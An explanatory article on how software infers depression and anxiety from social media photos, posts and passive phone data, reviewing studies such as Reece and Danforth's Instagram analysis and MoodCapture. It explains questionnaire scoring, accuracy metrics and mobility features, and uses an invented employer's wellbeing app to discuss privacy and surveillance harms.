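# Inferring depression and anxiety from social media photos and phone data: privacy and surveillance risks

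## What is inferred, from which data, and by whom

Software can estimate whether a person is depressed or anxious without asking them. Some of it uses what people publish, mainly photos, captions and other posts on social media. Some uses *passive data*, which a phone or wearable records automatically, such as location, steps, sleep, screen use and typing. Researchers call the measurement of behaviour and health from personal device data *digital phenotyping*. The result is an *inferred label*, a statement about a person (such as "probably depressed") that software derives from other data and that the person never disclosed.

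University groups developed many of these methods, often with student volunteers who installed a research app on their own phones. But an app company, social media platform or employer that holds the same data can run the same analysis.

### Diagnosis and questionnaire score

Depression in the medical sense is narrower than low mood. The World Health Organization's fact sheet *Depression* separates it from ordinary mood changes partly by duration, since an episode lasts most of the day, nearly every day, for at least two weeks. *Depression*, a *Lancet* review by Malhi, Bell and colleagues (2026), says a person must have at least five symptoms for at least two weeks, the main ones being low mood and loss of pleasure, and the symptoms must impair functioning. The clinician also has to rule out other causes, such as anaemia or an underactive thyroid, and sometimes follows the patient for days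 or weeks before making a diagnosis.

Anxiety disorders include generalised anxiety disorder, panic disorder, social anxiety and specific phobias. According to WHO's *Anxiety disorders* (2025), they differ from ordinary worry in that the fear or worry is intense, excessive and hard to control, interferes with daily life, and typically lasts several months or more.

Establishing any of this takes an interview with a trained person, which is slow and expensive, so the developers of inference software rarely have diagnoses to learn from. They have questionnaire scores. The usual ones are the PHQ scales for depression and the GAD scales for anxiety, short self-report forms whose names end in the number of questions (PHQ-9, PHQ-8, PHQ-2, GAD-7, GAD-2). The PHQ-4 joins the PHQ-2 to the GAD-2. Its two depression items ask how often, over the past two weeks, these problems have bothered the respondent:

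- "Little interest or pleasure in doing things"
- "Feeling down, depressed, or hopeless"

*OAK-Mind* (Ji, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the scoring as 0 points for "not at all", 1 for "several days", 2 for "more than half the days" and 3 for "nearly every day". The two anxiety items, on nervousness and on worry that the person can't stop, use the same scale, so each pair yields a score from 0 to 6 and the whole form 0 to 12. A score of 3 or more on either pair conventionally counts as high, without a clinician's assessment. Someone who answers "several days" to both depression items scores 2, and changing one answer to "more than half the days" would raise the score to 3.

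*Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* (Köse, Petzold and colleagues, 2025) explains why a high score is weaker evidence of depression than a diagnosis. A self-report form can't distinguish symptoms of depression from the same symptoms with another cause, and it doesn't account for whether they impair the person's life. The usual thresholds also favour catching as many cases as possible, so many people without depression score above them. Compared with interviews by trained diagnosticians, the PHQ-9 at its usual threshold of 10 correctly identifies 85% of people with major depression and 85% of people without it. Counting everyone above the threshold as depressed can overstate how common depression is by a factor of two to three.

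An inferred label therefore sits two removes from a diagnosis. The software estimates a score, and the score estimates the condition.

### Five steps from phone to label

Nearly all these systems follow the same steps. *A Comparative Study of Traditional Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Large Language Models* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives a complete example, with data from 215 students at Dartmouth College in the United States.

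1. Collect. The students' phones recorded movement, location, sleep and phone use hour by hour, in a project that ran from 2017 to 2022.
2. Turn into features. A feature is a number that summarises some piece of behaviour. The dataset had 172 of them, which researchers cut to 35. They include hours of sleep, time spent at home, time spent in other dormitories, and the share of time at home in which the phone detected activity or sound.
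3. Compare with a questionnaire. The students also filled in the PHQ-4. Feng and colleagues paired each score with two weeks of phone data and trained models to recognise which patterns went with which scores. A model that sorts people or moments into classes like this is a *classifier*.
4. Output a score. Given fresh phone data, the classifier returned one of four levels, from normal to severe.
5. Use the score. Feng and colleagues want it to trigger support before a crisis.

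When the data come from an Instagram account instead of phone sensors, only the first two steps change much. The raw data are images and captions, and a feature might be the brightness of a photo or the number of faces in it. The fifth step can vary whatever the data source, so a score that triggers a supportive message can just as easily trigger a call from the personnel department.

Developers also choose the severity cutoffs at step three. Feng and colleagues count a PHQ-4 total of 0 to 3 as normal, 4 to 6 as mild, 7 to 9 as moderate and 10 to 12 as severe. The more usual bands, which *Co-occurring health behaviors and mental health outcomes* applies to an ageing US population, are 0 to 2, 3 to 5, 6 to 8 and 9 to 12. A student with a total of 3, 6 or 9 is therefore rated one level less severe under the first scheme than under the second. Anyone judging such a system should check its cutoffs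 before considering its accuracy.

Large language models (LLMs), general AI models trained on text and often images, make the third step less demanding because they can draw conclusions from mixed data without special training. Ji and colleagues gave off-the-shelf LLMs a person's sleep, activity, location and phone use from two separate fortnights, along with that person's earlier questionnaire answers, but no labelled examples from other people. The LLMs had to judge whether symptoms had improved, held steady or worsened. They estimated a new answer to each question, added up the points and wrote out their reasons. The method still relies on the questionnaire, but software fills it in instead of the person. Because it needs no research dataset, more or less anyone who holds a person's phone data and one past score can attempt the inference.

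### Disclosure and inference

A person who fills in a PHQ-4 can see each question, skip it or shade the answer, and usually has some idea who will read it. Inference doesn't require this kind of disclosure. Feng and colleagues count that as an advantage because automatic detection relieves people of the burden of reporting on themselves, and Ji and colleagues likewise point out that repeated questionnaires are hard to keep up. Automatic detection does reduce that burden, but it also removes the opportunity to refuse that people have when they are asked a question.

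Feng and colleagues write that changes in sleep, movement or communication may show up before a person is consciously aware of a problem. If so, software could draw a conclusion about someone's health before they had noticed anything to disclose, and they would have trouble contesting it.

A classifier trained on people who answered questions about their mental health can then score people who never did. The Dartmouth students agreed to take part in a study, but their agreement is not consent from a stranger whose phone data somebody later feeds into the resulting model.

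### Recall, specificity and precision

Take ten people, four of whom have depression. A classifier flags five of the ten, as follows.

| | Depressed | Not depressed |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3 | 2 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 4 |

*Recall* is the share of truly depressed people whom the classifier flags. Medical papers call it sensitivity.

Recall = flagged and depressed ÷ all depressed = 3 ÷ 4 = 75%

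*Specificity* is the share of people without depression whom the classifier leaves unflagged.

Specificity = unflagged and not depressed ÷ all not depressed = 4 ÷ 6 = 67%

*Precision* is the share of flagged people who are truly depressed.

Precision = flagged and depressed ÷ all flagged = 3 ÷ 5 = 60%

Which of these measures matters depends on who is using them. A clinician who wants to avoid missing anyone looks at recall. Someone with a list of flagged names needs precision, the chance that a flagged person has the condition. Precision also depends on the *base rate*, the share of the screened population that has the condition. The example's base rate of 40% is unrealistically high for a general population. WHO's *World mental health today* (2025) puts the worldwide rate of depressive disorders at 5.7% among people aged 20 and over. At that rate, false flags would make up a much larger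 share of the list, even if recall and specificity stayed the same.

Overall accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, is the figure most likely to mislead. In the data Feng and colleagues used, 62% of samples fell in the normal band, so a program that labelled every sample "normal" would be right 62% of the time without finding anyone who was unwell.

### The case for early detection

Researchers build these tools because most people with depression or anxiety get little or no care. WHO estimates that 332 million people had a depressive disorder in 2021 and 359 million had an anxiety disorder. Even in high-income countries, only a third of people with major depression receive treatment. Worldwide, about 9% of people with depression receive the minimum treatment, meaning either a month of medication with four doctor visits or eight psychotherapy visits. Among 15- to 19-year-olds,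 the figure is below 5%. WHO estimates that 27.6% of people with anxiety disorders receive any treatment.

Malhi and colleagues write that people often go without a proper diagnosis for years after they first seek help. Patients usually complain first of bad sleep, pain or tiredness rather than sadness, and consultations are short. Phones and watches record sleep, so it's reasonable to hope that software might catch a change that a patient doesn't mention. Malhi and colleagues see a place for smartphones and activity trackers in monitoring mood once a clinician suspects depression, since a running record relies less on the patient's memory.

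NHS England Digital's *Mental Health, Learning Disability and Autism Overview Statistics, Quarter 1 2026-27* reports that 1,415,045 people were waiting for assessment, treatment or support at the end of July 2026. That total includes dementia assessment, neurodevelopmental assessment and addiction treatment, so fewer people were waiting for help with depression and anxiety alone. Among children and young people, 75,739 had been waiting more than two years for community mental health services.

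Waiting lists also weaken the argument for early detection, because software that finds more people with depression makes the lists longer without adding therapists. The global median is only 13 mental health workers per 100,000 people, according to WHO's *Over a billion people living with mental health conditions* (2025). Early detection is useful when some help can follow quickly, such as psychological treatment for anxiety through self-help manuals, websites and apps.

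Asking people directly is a simpler alternative to inference. Malhi and colleagues note that the two PHQ-2 questions can be enough to detect depression in practice, but they want a clinical evaluation too, because screening tools on their own both miss serious illness and overdiagnose. A developer who proposes to infer the answers to two short questions should explain why the system doesn't just ask them. The best reason is probably that people get tired of filling in forms repeatedly, while a phone can keep recording.

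### An invented employer, and three harms

A hypothetical employer offers its 10,000 staff a free wellbeing app. The app reads location, sleep and screen use and, if the employee links it, an Instagram account. It uses this data to estimate how likely the employee is to be depressed or anxious. The employer may mean well, but it also has a financial motive. WHO cites an estimate that 36 countries lose 12 billion working days a year to depression and anxiety, worth nearly US$1 trillion.

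Many of the terms used to judge such a system describe what could later happen to the invented app's data. *Secondary use* is the use of data for a purpose other than the one for which it was gathered, as when the employer collects sleep records to offer health tips and later uses them to plan night shifts. If the app's supplier removes the names and someone links a record back to the person it describes, that is *re-identification*. A *data broker*, a company that collects or buys personal data and sells it to others, might offer to buy the records. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives its strictest protection to *special category data*, which includes data about health. The EU AI Act defines an *emotion recognition system* as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data.

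Three things can go wrong for the staff. In the first of three invented examples, an employee named Anna has depression and has told nobody at work. The app flags her, and the flag reaches her manager. The label is correct, but it harms her by exposing a condition that Malhi and colleagues call profoundly stigmatising, and a better classifier would expose more people like her.

Ben has a new baby. His phone records interrupted sleep, evenings at home and screen use at three in the morning, and the app flags him too, although he isn't depressed. The false label harms him, and he can't correct it unless somebody tells him it exists. A more accurate classifier would help Ben, though it wouldn't help Anna.

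Carla applies for a promotion, and the panel, which has seen the scores, prefers a candidate who looks more resilient. The decision harms her whether her score was right or wrong. Such decisions can be well meant. A manager who quietly takes a demanding client away from Anna to spare her has also changed her career, based on something she never said. As long as the panel can see the scores, making them more accurate would only change which employees lose out.

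## How photos and posts are read for signs of depression and anxiety

The hypothetical wellbeing app reads an employee's Instagram account if the employee links one. The best-known study to look for signs of depression in real Instagram accounts is fairly small. *Instagram photos reveal predictive markers of depression* (Reece and Danforth, 2017) analysed 43,950 photos from 166 people, 71 of whom had a history of depression, to see whether software could measure differences between the two groups' photos.

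### The Instagram study

Reece and Danforth recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants with depression filled in a standard questionnaire, the CES-D, and answered questions about their history of the illness. Healthy participants had to have no such history. Both groups logged in to Instagram through the survey, and the researchers made a one-time copy of everything each participant had ever posted. The sample was therefore limited to experienced American online workers who used Instagram and were willing to give the researchers access to their accounts, which many people weren't.

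Reece and Danforth write that they excluded anyone with a CES-D score of 22 or higher, and also that 22 is the best cutoff for clinically relevant depression. If the rule covered the depressed group, nobody in that group scored as depressed when they took part. The rule may have applied only to the healthy volunteers, or it may be a mistake in the paper. Either way, the label means that someone has had a diagnosis, not that they were depressed on the day of a given photo.

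For each photo, software averaged the hue, saturation and brightness of all the pixels. Hue is the position on the colour spectrum, with low values for red and high values for blue. Saturation is vividness, so a low value means a greyish picture. The software also counted faces, as a rough measure of social life, and recorded likes, comments and whether the user had applied one of Instagram's filters, which change a photo's tint. It identified nothing in the pictures except faces, so photos of a funeral and a beach at dusk could produce similar numbers.

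Reece and Danforth then combined each person's posts from a single day into one row of data, called a *user-day*, for a total of 24,713 rows. Their statistical model estimated how each measurement changed the odds that a row came from someone in the depressed group.

| Measurement | Depressed group, compared with healthy group | Evidence in posts from before the first diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | Higher (bluer) | About as strong |
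| Saturation | Lower (greyer) | About as strong |
| Brightness | Lower (darker) | Somewhat weaker |
| Comments | More | About as strong |
| Likes | Fewer | About as strong |
| Photos with a face in them | More | About as strong |
| Faces per photo | Fewer | About as strong |
| Use of filters | Less | About as strong |
| Posts per day | More | No clear link |

When depressed participants did use a filter, they favoured Inkwell, which turns photos black and white, while healthy participants favoured Valencia, which lightens them.

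Ben, the invented employee with a new baby, might well photograph only the baby's face in a dim room at night. The darkness, the presence of a face and the low number of faces all point towards depression. Many likes might offset these signs.

Reece and Danforth also paid other workers to rate 13,184 of the photos for how happy, sad, interesting and likable they seemed. Photos from the depressed group were rated sadder and less happy, but the ratings were almost unrelated to how blue, dark or grey the photos were. Someone who removes gloomy pictures from their feed before linking it to an app could therefore easily leave in the ones whose colours are associated with depression.

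### Posts from before the diagnosis

People who learn that they have depression may identify with the diagnosis and choose pictures that express it. A model trained on whole account histories might detect this deliberate self-presentation instead of the illness. To rule that out, Reece and Danforth trained a separate model on all the healthy participants' posts but only the posts depressed participants made before their first diagnosis, which left 18,513 user-days.

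Most of the associations held, as the table shows. The second classifier was much less likely to label a user-day as depressed, and it identified about a third of the depressed user-days, compared with 70% for the classifier trained on all the posts. Reece and Danforth think this understates what the method can do, since the second classifier had far less data to learn from.

The depressed group's photos were probably older on average, because this analysis included their posts only up to diagnosis but the healthy group's up to the day of the study. Phone cameras and popular filters change from year to year, so some of the difference between the groups could also come from the age of the photos.

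### Days and people

The weakest part of the study is that it groups each person's photos by day, into "user-days". In *What Twitter Profile and Posted Images Reveal about Depression and Anxiety*, Guntuku, Preotiuc-Pietro and colleagues (2019) object to this because a questionnaire had measured depression only once per person, as a lasting trait.

The 166 participants contributed about 149 user-days each on average. If one depressed participant lives by the sea and photographs it every day, the data include 149 blue rows that all count as evidence about depression but come from one person. Treating those rows as separate observations makes the results look more certain than a sample of 166 can justify.

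If some of a person's days are in the training data and others are in the test data, a classifier can score well by recognising that person's habits. Guntuku and colleagues avoided this by keeping each user's data in only one of the two sets. Reece and Danforth report results averaged over five randomised runs, but do not mention separating the data by person.

Reece and Danforth grouped photos by day. Nobody with depression is depressed at every moment, so they thought a whole posting history was too coarse a unit and a single photo too fine. They borrowed the user-day from a 2013 study of new mothers by De Choudhury and colleagues. This reasoning is a good argument for asking people how they feel each day, but Reece and Danforth didn't do that. They gave every day in a depressed participant's history the same label, however far it was from an episode.

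### Depression and anxiety in Twitter pictures

For their own study, Guntuku and colleagues wanted more people than they could survey, so they used one model to produce the labels for another. They started with 28,749 Facebook users who had shared their status updates and taken a personality questionnaire with scales for depression and anxiety. From these they built a fairly simple statistical model that predicted the scores from words and topics. They checked it on 887 Twitter users who had filled in depression and anxiety questionnaires. Then they ran it on the tweets of 4,132 other users who had filled in neither, and treated the predicted scores as those users' depression and anxiety levels. They left out the text of tweets that contained images, so that a score and a picture never came from the same post.

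The researchers analysed composition and lighting as well as average colour, and used a commercial tagging service to label what each picture showed, such as a cat, a meal or a beach. They also measured facial expressions in profile pictures.

Users with high depression scores posted more pictures that were greyscale or had less vivid colours, and more pictures of text and animals. Perhaps more tellingly, they posted fewer pictures of sport, food, cars, outdoor activities and holidays by the sea. In profile pictures, they tended to appear alone and smile less, with neutral rather than openly sad expressions. Guntuku and colleagues suggest that people hesitate to display negative feelings in public, so low mood appears as a lack of cheerfulness.

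Anxiety left fainter traces. Anxious users' pictures were also greyer and less well composed, though by a smaller margin. They posted more portraits and selfies and more office scenes. Their profile pictures showed slightly more smiling, which Guntuku and colleagues read as a possible façade. Separating the two conditions is difficult in any case, because the depression and anxiety scores were themselves closely related, with a correlation of 0.67. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means that one quantity predicts the other perfectly.)

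How well the pictures predicted the scores depended almost entirely on which scores.

| Prediction | Correlation, depression | Correlation, anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Posted images, against scores inferred from text | 0.619 | 0.580 |
| Profile picture, against scores inferred from text | 0.311 | 0.429 |
| Posted images, against questionnaire scores | 0.167 | 0.175 |

Posted images accounted for 38% of the variation in depression scores that a language model inferred from text, but only about 3% of the variation in questionnaire scores (both figures are squared correlations). Much of the gap arises because the language model's scores correlated only 0.12 with the Twitter users' depression questionnaires and 0.20 with their anxiety questionnaires. The images were therefore mostly good at predicting the model's scores.

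Guntuku and colleagues defend the text-inferred scores as a usable substitute for questionnaires. When tested on surveyed users, an image model trained on those scores reached 0.164 for depression and 0.223 for anxiety, about as good as or better than a model trained directly on questionnaires. That is a fair case for using inferred scores in training, since training data is expensive to collect, but 0.223 is still not a strong result for any one person.

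The combined result for anxiety in the profile-picture row is 0.429, but software that only estimated demographic characteristics such as age and gender from the picture reached 0.403. Much of what looks like detecting anxiety from a face is therefore guessing from the person's apparent demographic group.

### Replication of the colour findings

The claim that depressed people post bluer, darker and greyer photos has been widely repeated, sometimes inaccurately. *Social Media for Mental Health* (2025), a survey of the field, appears to describe the Instagram result with the hue reversed, so that healthy people post the photos with higher hue. Several studies have tested parts of the claim on other people, but none of those below repeats the original design.

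Greyness is the most consistent sign in photos. Guntuku and colleagues found it among the 4,132 users whose scores were inferred from text, along with lower brightness for depression. In *Multimodal mental health analysis in social media* (2020), Yazdavar, Mahdavinejad and colleagues compared 3,981 Twitter users who appeared depressed with 4,789 who didn't, and found that the first group's pictures were less colourful and less saturated. Both results relied on labels drawn from what users had written. When Guntuku and colleagues repeated their analysis on users who had filled in questionnaires, no link between image features and depression or anxiety remained statistically significant after correction for the number of features tested. They take this as a reason to study larger samples.

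Age could explain some of the greyness in depressed users' photos. Guntuku and colleagues found that older users posted more vivid pictures, and this link (0.317) was stronger than the one between dull colours and depression (0.178). The depression link remained after they adjusted for age. Reece and Danforth's list of predictors doesn't include age. Among users who gave an age in Yazdavar and colleagues' study, the median was 17 for depressed users and 19 for the comparison group.

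The evidence that depressed people post bluer photos is weaker. *Identifying signals associated with psychiatric illness utilizing language and images* (Birnbaum, Norel and colleagues, 2020) had the best labels of any study here because clinicians had diagnosed the patients. Facebook pictures from 74 people with mood disorders, mostly major depression, contained more blue and less yellow than pictures from 70 healthy volunteers. Birnbaum and colleagues can't rule out differences in phone and camera quality as the reason. Yazdavar and colleagues also write that depressed users preferred bluer images, but they report a lower average level of blue in the pictures the depressed group shared.

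In *Young Adults' Instagram Posts and Depressive Moods*, Encinas-Monroy, Beltrán and colleagues followed 35 people in Mexico for 32 days and collected 325 posts. Average hue was 0.40 for participants with at least mild depressive symptoms and 0.37 for the others, a small difference in the expected direction. They found no difference in the number of faces and call the colour result inconclusive because the sample was small. They also counted each post as if it came from a different person, the same problem as with user-days.

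Average hue is an awkward measure because hue is a position on a colour wheel, where red sits at both 0 and 360 degrees. A picture made of two slightly different reds, one at each end of the scale, can have an average hue of blue-green. Anyone who reports that a group's photos are "bluer" based on average hue should show that the pictures contain more blue.

Even a reliable colour difference wouldn't be specific to depression. *Utilizing Instagram Data to Identify Usage Patterns Associated With Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorders* reports that people with those disorders also posted less colourful and less saturated images than healthy volunteers. Reece and Danforth asked readers to treat their results as leads rather than lasting facts, because social media habits change and models built on them become less accurate.

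### Photos from the front camera

People choose what they post, so their posts may reflect the image they want to present more than their mood. Nepal, Pillai and colleagues (2024), in *MoodCapture*, tried to avoid this by using unposed photos. They studied 177 people in the United States, all diagnosed with major depression in a clinical interview. For 90 days, an Android app asked participants to complete the PHQ-8 three times a day. When they reached the statement "I have felt down, depressed, or hopeless", the front camera took up to five pictures. Participants had agreed to background photos but didn't know when the app would take them. The only sign was a green dot at the top of the screen.

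This design fixes the mismatch in the Instagram study because each set of photos has a questionnaire score from the same moment. Nepal and colleagues replaced the usual 0-to-3 answers with a scale from 0 to 100 for each of the eight questions, and counted a total above 334 out of 800 as depressed. The classifier predicted whether a photo was taken when the person's total was above or below that threshold. The team removed photos that were blurred, had no face, or showed children or nudity, which left 110,272 images.

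The models were scored on balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, where guessing scores 0.50. A baseline that used only the participant's age, gender and time spent on the survey scored 0.52. A model that used the positions of points on the face, such as the corners of the lips and the line of the jaw, scored 0.60, and a neural network that used the whole photo scored 0.61. When estimating the score itself, the facial-points model was off by an average of 130 points out of 800, compared with 138 for the baseline.

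The face added a little, but lighting and background seem to have added nothing that Nepal and colleagues could measure. They used a general image model called BLIP to answer plain questions about the photos, such as whether the picture was well lit and which objects were in the background. About 81% of the photos were well lit, 95% were taken indoors, and white was the most common dominant colour, mainly because of walls and ceilings. Nepal and colleagues never tested whether a dim room or a pillow in the frame went with a higher score. The closest they came was giving a network whole photos, background included. Compared with using the facial points, this gained 0.01 in balanced accuracy but did worse on the other two measures.

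Every participant had major depression, so the classifier was separating bad moments from better ones within that group. Testing whether a front camera could pick out one depressed employee among healthy colleagues would require data from healthy people too. The participants were also 86% female and 84% white, and the model worked better for white participants. In an earlier attempt in 2015, Wang and colleagues found too little signal in 5,811 front-camera photos from 37 students to predict self-reported depression.

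### Words

Researchers have studied text for longer than pictures, and with better results. De Choudhury and colleagues (2013) examined Twitter accounts for posting frequency, emotional tone, writing style, references to depression and social network structure. According to the review *Machine Learning-Based Behavioral Diagnostic Tools for Depression*, they found that depressed users were less socially active, expressed more negative emotion, had more tightly knit social networks, and wrote more about relationships, medicine and religion. Their classifier was right about 71% of the time, which is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the users were depressed.

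Eichstaedt and colleagues (2018) checked Facebook posts against medical records instead of questionnaires. Birnbaum and colleagues describe this line of work as showing that status updates could predict a diagnosis of depression among people who came to an emergency department. A recorded diagnosis is a firmer label than a questionnaire result, but it misses anyone whose depression no doctor has recorded.

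Birnbaum and colleagues analysed 3.4 million private messages from Facebook Messenger and 142,390 images. Their patients had psychotic or mood disorders, and all the material dated from the 18 months before the first psychiatric hospitalisation. Patients with mood disorders used more first-person pronouns, swear words and words about the body, such as "blood" and "pain", than healthy volunteers did. The gap between the two groups in their use of negative emotion words widened as hospitalisation approached.

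Adding images did little to improve on the language model. When given a random pair of patients, one with a mood disorder and one with a psychotic disorder, the language model alone had a 72% chance of ranking them in the right order. Adding image features lowered that to 70%. Birnbaum and colleagues attribute the drop to the small number of participants, since a model with many features and few people to learn from easily picks up noise.

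Text is also a limited guide to someone's mood on a particular day. Encinas-Monroy and colleagues asked participants to rate their emotions each time they posted on Instagram, then compared the ratings with an automatic reading of the caption's tone. The correlation was about 0.1 in either direction for positive and negative feelings, so a caption's tone was almost no guide to how its writer felt.

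### Image-reading models in 2025 and 2026

All the results so far predate 2025, and most rely on features that researchers picked by hand. Newer systems use a general model to extract the relevant features from a picture. *A Multimodal Framework for Depression Detection during Covid-19 via Harvesting Social Media* (2025) uses two tools. One extracts any text in an image, since many tweeted pictures are screenshots or quotations. The other encodes images with little or no text and is trained on pictures from depressed and non-depressed users. Yazdavar and colleagues had already extracted text from images in 2020, but the newer framework combines this text with an analysis of the tweets and their topics.

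*VIS-DICT* (2026) uses CLIP, a general model trained on captioned pictures, to turn each image into a list of numbers representing its content, and combines these with a similar encoding of the post's text. It focuses mainly on posts that have no picture. A simple program would fill in the missing image values with zeros, which adds noise, so *VIS-DICT* takes stand-in values from a "visual dictionary". The score for a text-only post can therefore depend partly on an image that the person never shared.

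Other recent work skips the training step, as Ji and colleagues did with phone data. *Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models* (2026) uses LLMs to identify depressive emotions in posts, a method that can adapt as slang changes. The same approach can be used on pictures. Nepal and colleagues asked BLIP, an older and weaker model than today's, about light, location and company, and its answers were 89% to 98% accurate compared with those of human annotators. An app supplier can now ask a model in plain language whether the people in an employee's photos look isolated.

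The more flexible methods make a score harder for the person being scored to dispute. If the invented employer's app used the 2017 features, Anna could at least learn that her photos had counted against her because they were dark and showed few faces, and dispute that. The numbers from CLIP aren't labeled with features like these. An LLM can write out reasons, but a fluent explanation isn't evidence that the score is correct.

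Even with better image reading, someone still has to establish which accounts belong to depressed people, either to train the model or, when it needs no training, to find out how often it is right. Before accepting a supplier's accuracy figure for an image model, an ethics board should ask what the supplier compared the output with and whether the people in the test were also in the training data.

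## How phone recordings are turned into mood predictions

Unlike photos, which someone must take and post, passive data are recorded without any action by the user, so they also cover the nights and uneventful afternoons that nobody photographs. A single reading, such as a latitude and longitude at 14:05, doesn't indicate mood. Thousands of such readings are first combined into a feature, such as the share of the week a person spent at home.

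### From sensor readings to features

| Stream | What the phone or wearable records | Features that developers compute |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Latitude, longitude and time | Time at home, number of places visited, spread of movement |
| Motion sensor | Acceleration | Minutes spent walking, running, cycling or still |
| Sleep | Stillness, darkness, a locked screen, or a wristband's reading | Hours slept, bedtime, minutes awake during the night |
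| Screen and apps | Each lock and unlock, and the app in use | Unlocks per day, minutes of use |
| Microphone | Whether there is sound or speech nearby | Share of time at home with sound |
| Calls | Time, direction and whether anyone answered | Outgoing calls, number of different people called |
| Keyboard | Words typed and the time between keystrokes | Choice of words, typing speed |

Some features combine data streams. The list that Feng and colleagues used has separate entries for unlocking the phone at home, in a place of study and in a social setting, so the software has to match each unlock with the person's location.

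Call records can contain signs of a mood change even if no one listens to the calls. *Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder*, a systematic review, describes a year-long series of studies by Ludwig and colleagues. In the one or two weeks before a depressive episode, patients' outgoing calls, unanswered outgoing calls, number of conversation partners and screen-on time differed from those in their stable periods. However, the effects weren't consistent across measures or time windows, and findings from people with bipolar disorder may not apply to other people.

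The same feature can also matter a great deal for one person and hardly at all for another. Feng and colleagues measured how heavily a model relied on each feature for each student, on a scale where 1 means it relied on nothing else. The score for activity on foot ranged from 0.02 to 0.98 across students. The score for sleep duration varied less, from 0.08 to 0.39.

### Location variance, entropy and time at home

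The best-known movement features come from *Mobile Phone Sensor Correlates of Depressive Symptom Severity in Daily-Life Behavior* by Saeb, Zhang and colleagues (2015). Three of them can easily be calculated by hand.

*Location variance* measures how widely a person's positions are spread over the map:

Location variance = log (variance of latitude + variance of longitude)

The logarithm keeps a single long trip from swamping everything else.

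*Location entropy* measures how evenly a person divides their time among places. The software first groups nearby GPS points into places, then works out the share of time, *p*, spent in each:

Entropy = sum over all places of *p* × log₂(1/*p*)

Someone who never leaves one place has an entropy of 0. Entropy rises as a person visits more places and splits their time more evenly between them. Dividing it by log₂ of the number of places gives *normalised entropy*, which lies between 0 and 1. A commuter who travels 60 kilometres between home and office has high variance but low entropy, while someone who divides the day among five addresses on one street has low variance but high entropy.

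*Time at home* is the share of time spent in the place the software identifies as home, usually wherever the phone is overnight. For a nurse who always works nights, that place could be the hospital.

This example uses one invented week (168 hours) for each of two people on the hypothetical employer's staff. Anna has depression but keeps up a varied routine. Ben doesn't have depression and is on leave with his new baby.

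| Person and place | Hours | Share of time (*p*) | *p* × log₂(1/*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, home | 84 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Anna, office | 42 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Anna, sister's flat | 21 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Anna, library | 21 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| **Anna, entropy** | | | **1.75** |
| Ben, home | 147 | 0.875 | 0.17 |
| Ben, parents' house | 10.5 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| Ben, park | 10.5 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| **Ben, entropy** | | | **0.67** |

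Anna's normalised entropy is 0.88 and Ben's is 0.42. Anna spends 50% of her time at home and Ben spends 87.5%. Researchers associate low entropy and long hours at home with depression, so both features pick out Ben, who is the wrong person. The arithmetic is correct, but neither feature records why someone stayed at home.

### The early studies

In *StudentLife* (2014), the study that set the pattern for the field, Wang, Chen and colleagues at Dartmouth College followed 48 students through a ten-week term with an app that recorded activity, sleep, location and nearby conversation. Students who slept less had higher scores on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, with a correlation of about -0.36 at the start of term and -0.38 at the end. Students whose phones picked up fewer conversations also tended to score higher.

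Saeb and colleagues recruited 40 adults from outside the university for two weeks, but only 28 supplied enough data to analyse, and the movement results come from even fewer. Location variance and normalised entropy each had a correlation of -0.58 with PHQ-9 scores, so people who moved around less, or among fewer places, tended to report more symptoms. The regularity of a person's daily movements had a slightly stronger correlation, at -0.63. Longer phone use was correlated with more symptoms (0.54). Normalised entropy alone separated people with at least mild symptoms from the rest with 86.5% accuracy.

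These are strong correlations for psychology, and they explain much of the later enthusiasm. But with so few participants, two or three unusual people can change a correlation substantially. The direction of an effect can even reverse from one group to another, as NIMH's *Smartphone data may not reliably predict depression risk in diverse groups* reports for mobility among people on low incomes. Long-term studies do not always find the expected links either. Ji and colleagues cite one that tracked smartphone and social media use objectively and found that links with a person's later depression or anxiety were mostly small and not statistically significant.

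### GLOBEM and College Experience

Much current work relies on two publicly available datasets, so a new team no longer has to recruit its own volunteers.

| | GLOBEM | College Experience |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 497 | 215 |
| Period | Four yearly studies of ten weeks each | 2017 to 2022 |
| Devices | Phone and wearable | Phone |
| Streams | Location, phone use, sleep, steps | Activity, places, sound, phone use, sleep |
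| Surveys | Weekly, with the PHQ-4 | Weekly, with the PHQ-4 |

Dartmouth released College Experience in October 2024. Its five years take in the pandemic, when almost everyone stayed at home, whatever their mood.

Both datasets consist of students, which limits what a supplier can claim. Time spent in other people's dormitories, for example, is not a useful measure for an accountant. GLOBEM's developers also found that models performed substantially differently within one dataset than across several. A project called RADAR-MDD studied patients, collecting phone, wearable and symptom data from people with recurrent major depression for up to two years.

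### Forecasting a week ahead

Feng and colleagues compared fourteen models, from simple statistical ones to LLMs, at forecasting students' mental health. Each model used one week of a student's phone data to predict the student's PHQ-4 level (normal, mild, moderate or severe) at the end of the following week.

Their main measure was *macro-F1*. An F1 score combines precision and recall into one number that is high only if both are high:

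F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all the classes, so the few severe weeks count as much as the many normal ones. A model that misses unwell students therefore scores badly, even if its overall accuracy is high. The best score was 0.58, from a Transformer, a type of neural network that weighs different points in a sequence against each other.

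| Level | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Mild | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Moderate | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Severe | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Macro-F1 | | | 0.58 |

When the model forecast a severe week it was nearly always right, but it missed half of the severe weeks. Seven in ten of its moderate forecasts were wrong. Overall it was right 64% of the time, against 55% for calling every test week normal. (A much simpler network has exactly the same three figures for severe weeks, to four decimal places. Both models may have picked out the same few students, or someone may have copied a row by mistake.)

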